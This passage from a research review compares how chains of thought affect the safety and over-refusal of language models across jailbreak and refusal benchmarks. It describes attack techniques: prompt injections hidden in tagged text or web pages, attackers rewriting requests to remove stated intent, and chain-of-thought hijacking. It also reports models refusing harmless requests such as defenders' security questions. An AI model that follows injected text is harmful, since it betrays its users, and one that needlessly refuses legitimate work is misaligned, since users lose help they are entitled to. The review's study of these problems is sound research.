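| StrongREJECT, 1.5B model | 19.2 | 95.2 | 71.2 | 31.0 |
| StrongREJECT, 8B model | 46.6 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 61.3 |
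| StrongREJECT, 70B model | 55.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 86.9 |
| WildJailbreak, 1.5B model | 48.8 | 92.8 | 68.4 | 61.2 |
| WildJailbreak, 8B model | 48.8 | 96.8 | 70.8 | 52.0 |
| WildJailbreak, 70B model | 67.2 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 73.6 |

All six models were least safe when they reasoned for their normal length. Lengthening the chain helped, but removing it helped far more.

Removing the chain raises the safety score partly because the classifier then has only the answer to judge. When Jiang and colleagues scored chains and answers separately across the R1 family, 63.5% of the StrongREJECT responses contained a safe answer, but about a third of those answers followed an unsafe chain. The answers themselves must also have become safer, because the score without a chain is nearly 100%, well above 63.5%.

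The main results include no harmless requests, so it is harder to tell whether the models' judgement improved. Five of the six models had little safety training before DeepSeek distilled them, which makes their near-perfect scores surprising. They may have learned to refuse from R1's examples, or their answers without a chain of thought may be too poor to be very harmful.

The one-sentence chain changes the content of the reasoning as well as its length. It opens with a description of what the user wants, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that such openings often led to refusal in two of these models. It continues with a statement that the model can answer, which should encourage compliance.

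Removing the chain also removes the benefit of reasoning, so Jiang and colleagues tried to make the chains safer. They had R1-70b respond five times to each of 50,000 WildJailbreak prompts and kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard judged all five responses safe. They then fine-tuned two models on 40,000 of these prompts, each paired with one of its responses. The 7-billion-parameter model's StrongREJECT score rose from 36.4% to 53.4%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 46.6% to 62.3%. Both models largely kept their mathematics and coding skills.

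This gain is much smaller than the one from deleting the chain, which required no training. The filter may partly explain this, because it discarded every prompt on which R1-70b sometimes failed, and those were probably the most useful examples for training the smaller models. Training on GPT-3.5's direct answers to the same prompts raised both StrongREJECT scores above 95%, but cut the smaller model's score on one coding test from 39.3% to 14.5%.

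### Switching thinking on in open hybrid models

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, using harmful requests from two public datasets. Mao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. The table gives the share of final answers judged harmful.

| Study | Qwen3 model | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) | Change (points) |
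|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues | 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 | +5.7 |
| Latif and colleagues | 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 | +9.1 |
| Latif and colleagues | 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 | +2.5 |
| Latif and colleagues | 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 | +1.7 |
| Mao and colleagues | 8B | 35.4 | 41.4 | +6.0 |
| Mao and colleagues | 14B | 32.3 | 35.6 | +3.3 |
| Mao and colleagues | 32B | 30.9 | 41.5 | +10.6 |

Thinking raised the harmful rate in all seven comparisons. The 8B result from Latif and colleagues narrowly missed statistical significance. With 2,000 prompts, the margin of error on each of Mao and colleagues' differences is roughly 3 points, which their 14B result barely exceeds. But Gao and colleagues found that thinking made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer.

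These tests used only harmful prompts, so they can't show whether thinking made the models more compliant in general or only with harmful requests. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four open reasoning models 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They sampled 32 answers per prompt in each mode and recorded whether most were refusals.

Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same outcome in both modes, depending on the model and the set of prompts. When thinking changed the outcome, it moved Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning towards compliance and gpt-oss-20b towards refusal. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts.

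Reasoning may change so little because the decision to comply or refuse is mostly made before the chain of thought begins. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity at the first token of the chain. It predicted refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. When they kept the first fifth of a chain and varied the rest, the outcome usually stayed the same.

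Yamaguchi and colleagues' identity theft example, where the outcome depended on the chain of thought, is probably one of the minority of prompts where thinking can make a difference.

Ri and colleagues also tested SafePath, a method that inserts a short safety reminder at the start of the model's reasoning without changing its weights. The last column below is Youden's J, calculated from their figures.

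| Without → with the reminder | Harmful prompts answered (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 → 68.2 | 6.0 → 13.5 | 0.07 → 0.18 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 → 30.7 | 21.2 → 49.1 | 0.08 → 0.20 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 → 31.9 | 38.5 → 71.9 | 0.14 → −0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5 → 22.5 | 44.9 → 48.8 | 0.29 → 0.29 |

They conclude that methods of this kind mostly reduce one error by increasing the other. That is fair for gpt-oss-20b, but the reminder helped Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3 distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones somewhat better. The reminder made Phi-4-Reasoning slightly more likely to refuse a harmless prompt than a harmful one. Ri and colleagues chose difficult harmful prompts, which partly explains why J is so low throughout.

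### Claude with extended thinking on and off

Claude's results are more favourable to reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1 give error rates with extended thinking on and off. The harmful requests plainly broke Anthropic's usage policy. The harmless ones touched on sensitive subjects, such as how to store ammunition at home. An automatic grader scored the answers.

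Anthropic published a margin of error for each rate. The margins on the differences below combine those figures, assuming the two modes' errors were independent.

| Model | Harmful answers, off → on (%) | Difference (points) | Needless refusals, off → on (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 1.73 → 0.35 | −1.38 ± 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.26 | −0.38 ± 0.31 |
| Sonnet 4 | 1.41 → 0.60 | −0.81 ± 0.37 | 0.43 → 0.03 | −0.40 ± 0.20 |
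| Opus 4 | 2.08 → 1.06 | −1.02 ± 0.48 | 0.12 → 0.02 | −0.10 ± 0.12 |
| Opus 4, retested in English | 3.12 → 2.33 | −0.79 ± 0.86 | 0.09 → 0.01 | −0.08 ± 0.16 |
| Opus 4.1, English | 1.55 → 0.94 | −0.61 ± 0.58 | 0.13 → 0.04 | −0.09 ± 0.18 |

All ten differences favour thinking, and six exceed their margins. For both Sonnet models, harmful answers and needless refusals each fell by more than the margin. OpenAI reported both improvements for o1, but compared it with a different model. Here the weights are the same, so this is considerably better evidence that reasoning can reduce both errors. Thinking also reduced Opus 4's harmful answers from 1.61% to 0.87% when Anthropic tested it with extra safeguards that blocked dangerous answers about biology.

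Thinking made a bigger difference against jailbreaks. On StrongREJECT, an attacking model tried several techniques on each request, and Anthropic measured the share of requests for which at least one technique worked. Extended thinking cut that share from 18.21% to 2.24% for Opus 4, from 6.71% to 2.24% for Sonnet 4, and from 31.95% to 10.22% for Sonnet 3.7.

The plain requests were easy for these models. Sonnet 4's drop in needless refusals, for example, was only four requests in a thousand. Anthropic also tested ambiguous requests in both modes, using human raters, but didn't publish separate rates for each mode. It reported that extended thinking led to better safety decisions in complex, multi-turn conversations, especially about cybersecurity and self-harm. These models date from 2025, and Anthropic has since released newer ones, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current versions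 of Claude.

### When more reasoning helps

OpenAI had already examined longer reasoning in January 2025. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini spent on their chains of thought while under attack, without training the models against the attacks. The study is old but still useful because it separates clear rules from ambiguous ones.

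More reasoning helped most when the right response was beyond dispute. In one test, the prompt told the model to ignore any text between two tags, where the attacker had placed text meant to make it answer "42" to an arithmetic problem. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had hidden an instruction to output the word "COMPROMISED". In most such tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more.

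Longer reasoning also protected better against StrongREJECT's fixed set of jailbreaks, as Guan and colleagues found for o1. Forty human testers attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break it at the lowest of five reasoning settings and 22.6 at the highest. The three settings in between were nearly the same, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts.

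The benefit largely disappeared when the attacker could rewrite the forbidden request. An attacking model got up to 25 attempts to obtain information relevant to each StrongREJECT question. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target model reasoned. It typically tried removing the stated bad intent early on.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's policy. The rewritten requests often asked for dual-use information that the policy may allow. In a related test, the model was asked how people used to plagiarise academic work without being caught, and it listed familiar methods such as copying text without credit. The grader counted this as help with wrongdoing, but Zaremba and colleagues saw nothing illegal in it.

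Removing the bad intent from a request lowers *p* in the decision rule, so some of these "successful attacks" may have been reasonable answers. Longer reasoning can't make up for a policy that is unclear about how to handle such requests.

A longer chain of thought is not always better. At every effort setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest chains than on cases of median length. Zaremba and colleagues think the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops, but difficult attacks could also cause both the long chains and the failures. Long stretches of harmless reasoning can make a model less likely to refuse, a vulnerability known as chain-of-thought hijacking.

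The effect of longer reasoning also depends on whether anyone else can read the chain. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that forcing small open models to reason for longer made them more robust when the chain was hidden, but consistently less robust when it was visible. This may be because a longer chain has more chances to reveal something harmful. If each passage independently had a 1% chance of doing so, a chain of 10 passages would leak about 10% of the time and a chain of 100 about 63%. The Qwen3 results from Latif and colleagues fit this pattern. Thinking raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.1 points when they counted only harmful answers, and by 5.2 to 13.4 points when they also counted harmful chains.

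### What determines whether reasoning helps

Differences in safety training most likely explain why thinking made some models safer and others less safe. Thinking made Claude safer and moved gpt-oss-20b, which Yamaguchi and colleagues describe as trained with deliberative alignment, towards refusal. But thinking made most of the Qwen3 models less safe, and R1's distilled models were safer without their normal chains of thought. These models also come from different developers and differ in other ways, so the pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that safety training is the cause.

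Poor recognition of harm probably isn't the main problem. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that thinking made models more accurate at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, though at strict settings it could make them miss more unsafe ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly labelled 1,095 safe examples as unsafe without thinking, and thinking introduced only 63 new errors of that kind. A model can therefore judge requests better when it thinks and still comply with more of the harmful ones, as happens in self-jailbreaking. Safety training has to teach it to act on its judgement.

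Further training can also make a model safer without switching off its reasoning. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. Its unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.5% of the Qwen2.5 model it was built on, and its mathematics score barely changed. This was a single training run, and the same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. The researchers had also checked earlier versions on the test prompts, so the improvement needs to be confirmed on new ones.

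Model size explains much less. Among the Qwen3 models, harmful answers increased most at 1.7 and 32 billion parameters and less at the sizes in between. The two studies that tested the 8B model also measured quite different increases, which suggests that the choice of prompts and grader matters at least as much as size.

The type of request matters, but its effect depends on the model's training, because recognizing a disguised harmful request only helps if the model then refuses it. Longer reasoning helped o1 recognize tricks when the rule was clear, and thinking made Claude much harder to jailbreak. WildJailbreak's prompts are also disguised, yet Qwen3 gave more harmful answers to them with thinking on.

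A direct test would add safety training to one hybrid model's thinking mode and measure the difference between the modes before and after. It should also report results by severity. Anthropic's harmful requests ranged from bioweapons to hate speech, but the published rates average across all of them, so they don't show whether thinking prevented the most dangerous answers or mainly the milder ones.

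## Refusals of harmless requests in current models

Anthropic tested extended thinking on harmless requests that Claude already answered almost every time, so reasoning had little room to improve the results. o1 scored five points higher than GPT-4o on XSTest, but that test now has the same problem because leading models answer almost all of its harmless questions. On harder tests, models that reason still refuse many harmless requests, sometimes more than models without a chain of thought.

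### Why XSTest no longer separates leading models

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless question can resemble a dangerous one. Some contain a word with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others apply a violent verb to a garden weed, set a crime in a video game, or ask for a fictional character's private details. They also made 200 dangerous questions through small edits, such as changing the thing to kill from a Python process to a person, to identify models that answer everything.

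In 2023, models' results on the test differed widely. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions with Meta's original system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and 14% without it. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues blame lexical overfitting, an oversensitivity to particular words. Leading models now rarely make this mistake, which a chain of thought should prevent, since working out that a can of coke is a drink takes only one step.

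Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks to six models. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused in its own words. OR-Bench-Hard contains supposedly harmless prompts selected because models tended to refuse them, while StrongREJECT contains harmful prompts.

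| Refused (%) | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

On XSTest, the models each refused between one and seven of the 250 harmless questions, so reasoning could reduce these refusals very little. The test can still detect training that makes models refuse far too many of them, as it did with the smaller RealSafe-R1 models.

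On FalseReject, the same six models' refusal rates span 30 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash refused the fewest of these prompts but refused 94.9% of the harmful prompts, so it wasn't simply permissive. Both OpenAI models used reasoning tokens during these tests and still refused 26.3% and 36.7% of the FalseReject prompts. There was no run with reasoning switched off, so we can't tell whether reasoning made them refuse more or fewer prompts.

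### How FalseReject finds prompts that models refuse

*FalseReject* describes an automated search for harmless prompts that provoke refusals. A language model first extracts people, places, objects and ideas from toxic prompts in older datasets. A generator uses this material to write a prompt that looks dangerous but isn't. A discriminator then judges whether the prompt is really unsafe and explains why, and the generator uses the explanation to make its next attempt look more dangerous. A prompt remains a candidate only if at least one of four other models refuses to answer it. A final model checks that the prompt is harmless. Human annotators also screened the test set, which has about 1,100 prompts in 44 categories.

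Because the method selects for refusals, the resulting rates are a poor guide to how often models refuse in ordinary use. "Harmless" is also defined more loosely here than in XSTest. The annotators kept prompts that seemed sensitive but that a model could answer safely with enough context. Some people who send such a prompt may mean harm, so a cautious partial answer could be better than full compliance.

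The benchmark's first results, published in 2025, covered 29 models. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest compliance rate, at 87.5%. The other two reasoning models, o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, complied less often than the average model without a chain of thought. R1's score is weak evidence of good judgement, because R1 also answered many harmful requests. o1's score is more informative, because OpenAI had trained o1 to reason over safety policies. It still complied less often than Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny chat model with a compliance rate of 78.4%. Training a model to reason about safety evidently doesn't guarantee that it will recognise difficult harmless requests as harmless.

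Newer models seem to refuse fewer harmless requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 84.3% of the prompts in 2025, while Haiku 4.5 refused 45.2% in Jordan's tests. The two studies graded answers differently, which may account for part of the drop, and neither identifies what Anthropic changed.

### What training on structured reasoning changed

FalseReject also includes 15,000 training prompts with answers that follow a fixed plan. Each answer points out that the request has a safe and an unsafe reading, responds to the safe one in detail, explains the concerns about the unsafe one, and closes with a caution. One version of the training set has only these answers, and the other adds chains of thought from R1.

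The researchers fine-tuned five small base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 of the structured ones. They scored the results by "useful safety rate", the share of replies that either made the right choice between refusing and answering or gave a safe partial answer. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Training data | StrongREJECT (harmful) | FalseReject (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) |
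|---|---|---|---|
| General chat examples | 99.4 | 57.4 | 44.6 |
| The same, plus structured answers | 99.7 | 98.8 | 64.7 |
| General reasoning examples | 38.3 | 97.3 | 98.3 |
| The same, plus structured chains and answers | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The model that learned from general reasoning examples rarely refused harmless prompts, but it rarely refused harmful ones either. Its low over-refusal reflects a lack of safety training, as R1's probably does. Structured answers raised the chat model's FalseReject score by 41 points without any separate chain of thought. The reasoning model did far better on OR-Bench-Hard, but it had already scored 98.3 there before seeing any structured examples.

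The near-perfect scores may also exaggerate how well the models tell requests apart. A safe partial answer counts as a success on both kinds of prompt, so a model could score close to 100 everywhere by giving the same hedged reply to every prompt. The FalseReject test prompts also came from the same process as the training prompts, which makes them an easy test of what the model had learned.

### Defenders who sound like attackers

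Over-refusal is a practical problem in computer security because defenders have to discuss attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests it received, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

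The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. Refusals were most common for system hardening (43.8%) and malware analysis (34.3%), and the models refused no requests for help with reading logs. The ratio probably overstates the effect of vocabulary alone. Although Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as semantically equivalent, the groups contain different requests, and those with the sensitive words may also concern riskier tasks.

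Models refused 21.8% of requests from users who said they were authorised, for instance by mentioning the competition, and 11.6% of requests from users who didn't. The rate reached 50% when such a claim accompanied a sensitive word, although the published percentages imply that this figure comes from only about ten requests. After the researchers reworded refused requests to remove the claim, the rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Their description suggests that they retried only the refused requests. If so, the rate couldn't have risen, and some requests might have succeeded on a second attempt without rewording.

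Under the decision rule, a claim of authorisation should count against a user only if wrongdoers make it more often than honest people do. That may be true in jailbreak attempts, and Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learned from those attempts to treat the claim as a warning sign. This was a mistake in a competition where every request was legitimate.

Their refusal counts also need some caution. They searched replies for typical refusal phrases and counted generic guidance as refusal, so the counts would include some reasonable safe-completions. Phrase matching can also greatly overcount refusals. Jordan measured GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8% with phrase matching but 20.9% with the judge models, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers.

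None of the three models in the competition study writes a chain of thought before answering, so we don't know whether reasoning models show the same effect. It may be harder for them to avoid than the mistakes in XSTest, because the chat models were evidently reacting to a request's general resemblance to attacks. A statistical model that used each request's overall meaning predicted refusals fairly well (0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but one that used only sensitive words and claims of authorisation did little better than chance (0.57).

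Campbell and colleagues want models to analyse intent instead. But a defender and an attacker can use exactly the same words to ask how a piece of malware survives a restart, so reasoning about those words can't reveal who sent them. A model could still work out in its chain of thought that the explanation gives an attacker little they couldn't find elsewhere (a low *u*) and helps a defender a great deal (a high *b*).

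### Refusals that the model never wrote

Refusals in deployed systems can come from the model, an input classifier or an output filter. The classifier can stop a request before the model answers or while it is writing, and the filter can withhold text that the model has already written. Only the model's own refusals can reflect its reasoning about the request, but many tests record all three kinds the same way.

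In Jordan's tests, the input classifier for Claude Opus 5 blocked 794 of the 7,664 prompts, or 10.4%, and the model itself refused 790. The classifier therefore accounted for about half of the apparent refusals. Its share was larger on OR-Bench-Hard, where it blocked 17.4% of prompts and Opus 5 refused a further 6.2%. If better reasoning halved the model's own refusals there, the combined rate would fall only from 23.6% to 20.5%, and a tester who saw only that rate would conclude that reasoning made little difference.

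The classifier blocked a larger share of OR-Bench-Hard's supposedly harmless prompts than of StrongREJECT's harmful ones (16.3%). It may screen for a few high-risk subjects rather than for harm in general, though Jordan's figures aren't enough to confirm this. The other models had far fewer blocks: 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 57 for the two Gemini models together, and none for Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini. Output filters were triggered only four times.

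Blocks also occur in more ordinary conversations. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 610 conversations related to mental health. Opus 5 refused ten, Claude Fable 5 refused three, and the other 18 models refused none. Opus 5's refusals mostly concerned psychiatric medication and clinicians' questions about patient care, while Fable 5's all concerned neurodegeneration, including Alzheimer's disease. All 13 refusals were empty replies with a refusal code, which looks more like a filter than the models' own behaviour, although Flathers and colleagues attribute them to the models. If a filter was responsible, better reasoning would not have produced an answer.

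### How much reasoning itself contributes

Anthropic's comparison of Claude with thinking on and off remains the best evidence that reasoning reduces needless refusals, but other comparisons are less favourable. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared the two modes in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and found that reasoning changed how often the models declined in their own words by at most 1.5 percentage points. Reasoning had a clearer effect on how Qwen3-32B declined, cutting bare refusals from 18.3% to 8.9% and raising the share with ethical reasons from 75.4% to 82.9%, but the other models didn't all follow this pattern. The overall refusal rates don't distinguish justified refusals from needless ones, so a rise in justified refusals could hide a fall in needless ones.

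Ri and colleagues did separate the two and found no open model that improved on both. They also measured how clearly a model's internal activity differed between reasoning chains that would end in refusal and those that would end in compliance. In all four models, the difference was clear at the first step, faded in the middle and returned towards the end. The weaker difference in the middle may mean that some decisions can still change after the chain has begun.

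Training can make the reasoning more useful. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* compares versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same starting point and training data, all of which reason before answering. Its main score combines resistance to attacks, *s*, with compliance on harmless prompts from XSTest, FalseReject and a third benchmark, *c*:

√((*s*² + *c*²) / 2).

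The version whose reward on harmful prompts depended only on the answer's safety scored 0.892. SEAR-1.5B, which had a separate reward for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning chain, scored 0.930. Every version had a reasoning chain, so this is good evidence that what a model does in its chain can matter. But a model that resisted every attack and refused every harmless request would still score 0.71, so it is unclear from the combined score how much of the gain came from fewer needless refusals.

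Prompting a model to reason reduces false refusals much less than training it to reason. *Refuse without Refusal* tested prompting by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts of models already fine-tuned on different kinds of refusal. The effect on false refusals was small and inconsistent across four model families, and it didn't close the gap between models trained on stock refusal statements and those trained only on reasons.

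## Refusal across graded levels of severity

A few benchmarks grade requests by severity, so researchers can check whether a model refuses the most dangerous ones most often. The results give some evidence that compliance falls as the harm grows. But the benchmarks measure severity in different ways, and some of the refusals they count come from filters rather than from a model's reasoning.

### Three risk levels in SafeRBench

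Gao and colleagues built SafeRBench from 24,750 harmful queries in public datasets. GPT-3.5 labeled each query by category and risk level, and people then filtered the queries and checked samples of the labels. The final set has 1,128 queries, spread evenly over three risk levels and six categories, including privacy abuse and environmental threats.

The risk levels are a questionable measure of severity, because harm to one person ranks lower than harm to a group. A vague question about killing a neighbour could rank below an equally vague one about harassing a club. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which grades answers instead of queries, also ranks harm to individuals lower, though less sharply. It puts the death of individuals in the middle of its three levels and reserves the top level for harms that take national or international resources to repair.

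SafeRBench's levels also mix severity with intent. Gao and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to call a query low risk if it seemed curious or academic, and high risk if it showed a clear, deliberate wish to cause harm. In the decision rule, intent determines *p* and the size of the harm is *h*. A model that refuses more of the high-risk queries may be reacting to the stated intent without weighing the harm at all. (The harm grades that Yuan and colleagues used for unsafe answers also mix two things, severity and likelihood.)

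Some of the risk labels are hard to defend. "Are there any legal ways to purchase a semi-automatic machine gun?" counts as high risk, although the user asks only about legal ways. Thirty-five annotators agreed with 97.7% of the risk levels, but they checked them by comparing two queries at a time. Their agreement suggests they would rank the queries in much the same order, but it doesn't show that the boundaries between levels are in sensible places.

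### What happened as the risk level rose

Gao and colleagues tested 19 reasoning models from five Asian developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic. GPT-4o gave each passage of a chain of thought one of six labels: a guess about the user's intent, a warning that the request breaks a law or norm, harmful content, a move to a safe alternative, a reference to an outside source, or other. On 200 chains labelled by experts, GPT-4o's labels matched the experts' labels 89.4% of the time.

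As the risk level rose, warnings and safe alternatives made up more of the reasoning chain, and the answers became harder to put into practice. However, more answers also fell into the most harmful of four classes. Gao and colleagues conclude that models limit the practical use of a dangerous answer but do not suppress the harmful ideas in it.

A simpler explanation is that more severe requests make more harmful answers possible. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 low-risk queries and 20 of 100 high-risk ones. If no answer to a low-risk query falls in the top class and every answer to a high-risk query does, the number of answers in that class rises from 0 to 20 even though the model is more careful with high-risk queries. The model may still not be careful enough. If each high-risk answer does ten times as much damage as a low-risk one, total damage rises more than sixfold, because compliance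 falls by only a third.

Both scores for answers have problems. The harm score drops when an answer includes disclaimers, although a warning won't stop a deliberate wrongdoer. The practicality score ignores whether the advice is harmful. For example, one user wanted to fool a friend's girlfriend into giving him lifts. Qwen3-32B refused to help with manipulation and suggested honest communication instead, and this answer got the lowest score for harm and the highest for practicality. Some of the fall in practicality at higher risk levels may therefore come from models offering safe advice less often, rather than from their withholding dangerous advice.

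SafeRBench also has no harmless queries, and one of its measures counts every answer without an explicit refusal as a risk. When a user asked how to divert a river without anyone noticing, Moonshot's Kimi replied that this could not be done secretly and explained the damage it would cause. The answer scored zero for harm but counted against Kimi because it contained no refusal. A model that refused everything would do very well on this measure, and no other test in the benchmark would expose it.

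### Thinking mode and model size

The overall safety score combines ten measures, including response length and complexity, which both raise the score, so the individual measures are more useful. The table gives results in percent for models with reasoning on. Gao and colleagues rescaled the harm score so that 100 is the worst.

| Model | Harmful share of chain | Answers with no explicit refusal | Harm score of answers | Overall safety |
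|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.3 | 99.2 | 65.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7 | 70.2 | 10.2 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.9 | 46.2 | 4.3 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.0 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.6 | 79.6 | 20.7 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.1 | 85.3 | 22.9 | 51.4 |

Gao and colleagues compared the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made the smallest model riskier. In mid-sized models, it made answers less harmful and less practical, and raised the refusal rate. In the largest, Qwen3-235B, it made answers more harmful. The researchers attribute this increase to an "always-help" tendency, in which a very capable model finds a legitimate premise for a harmful request and then answers it well.

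This resembles self-jailbreaking, but the evidence that size is the cause is weak. The reversal at the largest size depends on a single model, which Alibaba may have trained differently. In FlagEval's tests, a later version of Qwen3-235B gave harmful help less than a third as often as the first version, though both were the same size. The improvement in mid-sized models also conflicts with the results of Latif et al. and Mao et al., who found that thinking raised the rate of harmful answers at every size they tested, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Mao et al. used disguised requests, which may explain their result, but Latif et al. did not rely on jailbreaks.

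Gao and colleagues also report that models whose chains more often recognised the user's intent gave much less harmful answers (a rank correlation of −0.95 across the 19 models). This result is partly built into the measure, because a chain counts as recognising intent only if it contains a guess about the intent and later moves to a safe alternative. In one published example, Qwen3-235B opened by restating a request about stealing bank details. GPT-4o labelled this as a guess about intent, but the chain didn't count as recognising intent because it went straight on to methods. The correlation therefore mostly shows that chains which turn to safe alternatives lead to safer answers.

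Answers also varied by subject. Queries about cybersecurity and privacy got the most practical answers, even though models usually recognised the attack-related intent. For queries about ethics and social harm, models recognised the intent and left out practical detail. Part of this gap would probably appear with harmless questions too, since technical questions call for technical answers.

SafeRBench covers both thinking modes and three risk levels, so comparing the modes at each level could have shown whether reasoning makes models more sensitive to severity. But Gao and colleagues report the effect of thinking across all queries together, and the effect of risk level without separating the modes.

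### The same task with a more dangerous target

RefusalBench, the biology benchmark by Weidener and colleagues, isolates severity much better. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets, each with three versions of one protein-design task. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a human protein in the harmless version, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and to a staphylococcal toxin in the dual-use version. The wording barely changes, so a difference in refusals should reflect the target.

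The researchers gave each prompt to 19 models five times. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The average refusal rate across all models rose from 20.0% on harmless prompts to 33.6% on borderline prompts and 41.8% on dual-use prompts. This average is misleading because most of the rise came from the four Claude models, which refused 43.8%, 93.1% and 100% of the time at the three levels. The other 15 models refused 12.9%, 16.5% and 25.2% of the time.

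Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 openly harmful requests, with no defensive or medical purpose, that any well-trained model should refuse. These are in the fourth column of the table.

| Refused (%) | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use | Openly harmful | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 100 | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100 | 100 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3 | 15.7 | 42.1 | 10.7 | 0.379 |
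| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 100 | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 96.0 | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 100 | 0.038 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 14.7 | −0.004 |

Eight of the 19 models refused at least 95% of the openly harmful requests, but their refusal rates on the harmless prompts ranged from 3.0% (Grok 4.20) to 91.5% (Kimi K2.6). Knowing that a model reliably refuses openly harmful requests is therefore almost no help in predicting how it treats legitimate research.

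Youden's J here is the sum of two increases in the refusal rate, from harmless to borderline prompts and from borderline to dual-use prompts, but it doesn't show how large each increase is. For Grok 4.20 they are 51.0 and 27.7 points, so its refusals rise substantially at each step. For Claude Opus 4.6 they are 58.2 and 8.5 points. Opus 4.6 distinguishes human proteins from pathogens but treats nearly all pathogens alike, much as OpenAI's old policy treated all wrongdoing alike.

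GPT-5.5's steps are −6.0 and 35.8 points, and Claude Opus 4.7's are 19.6 and 3.8. The two models have similar J scores for quite different reasons. GPT-5.5 becomes stricter only at the top tier, whereas Opus 4.7 is already so strict with human proteins that it has little room to become stricter. (GPT-5.5's drop of 6 points amounts to about three of the 47 prompts, so it may be noise.)

Opus 4.7 also shows that more refusals don't necessarily mean more safety. It refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of those were harmless. Both versions already refused every dual-use prompt, so the change made Opus 4.7 less useful without catching any more of them.

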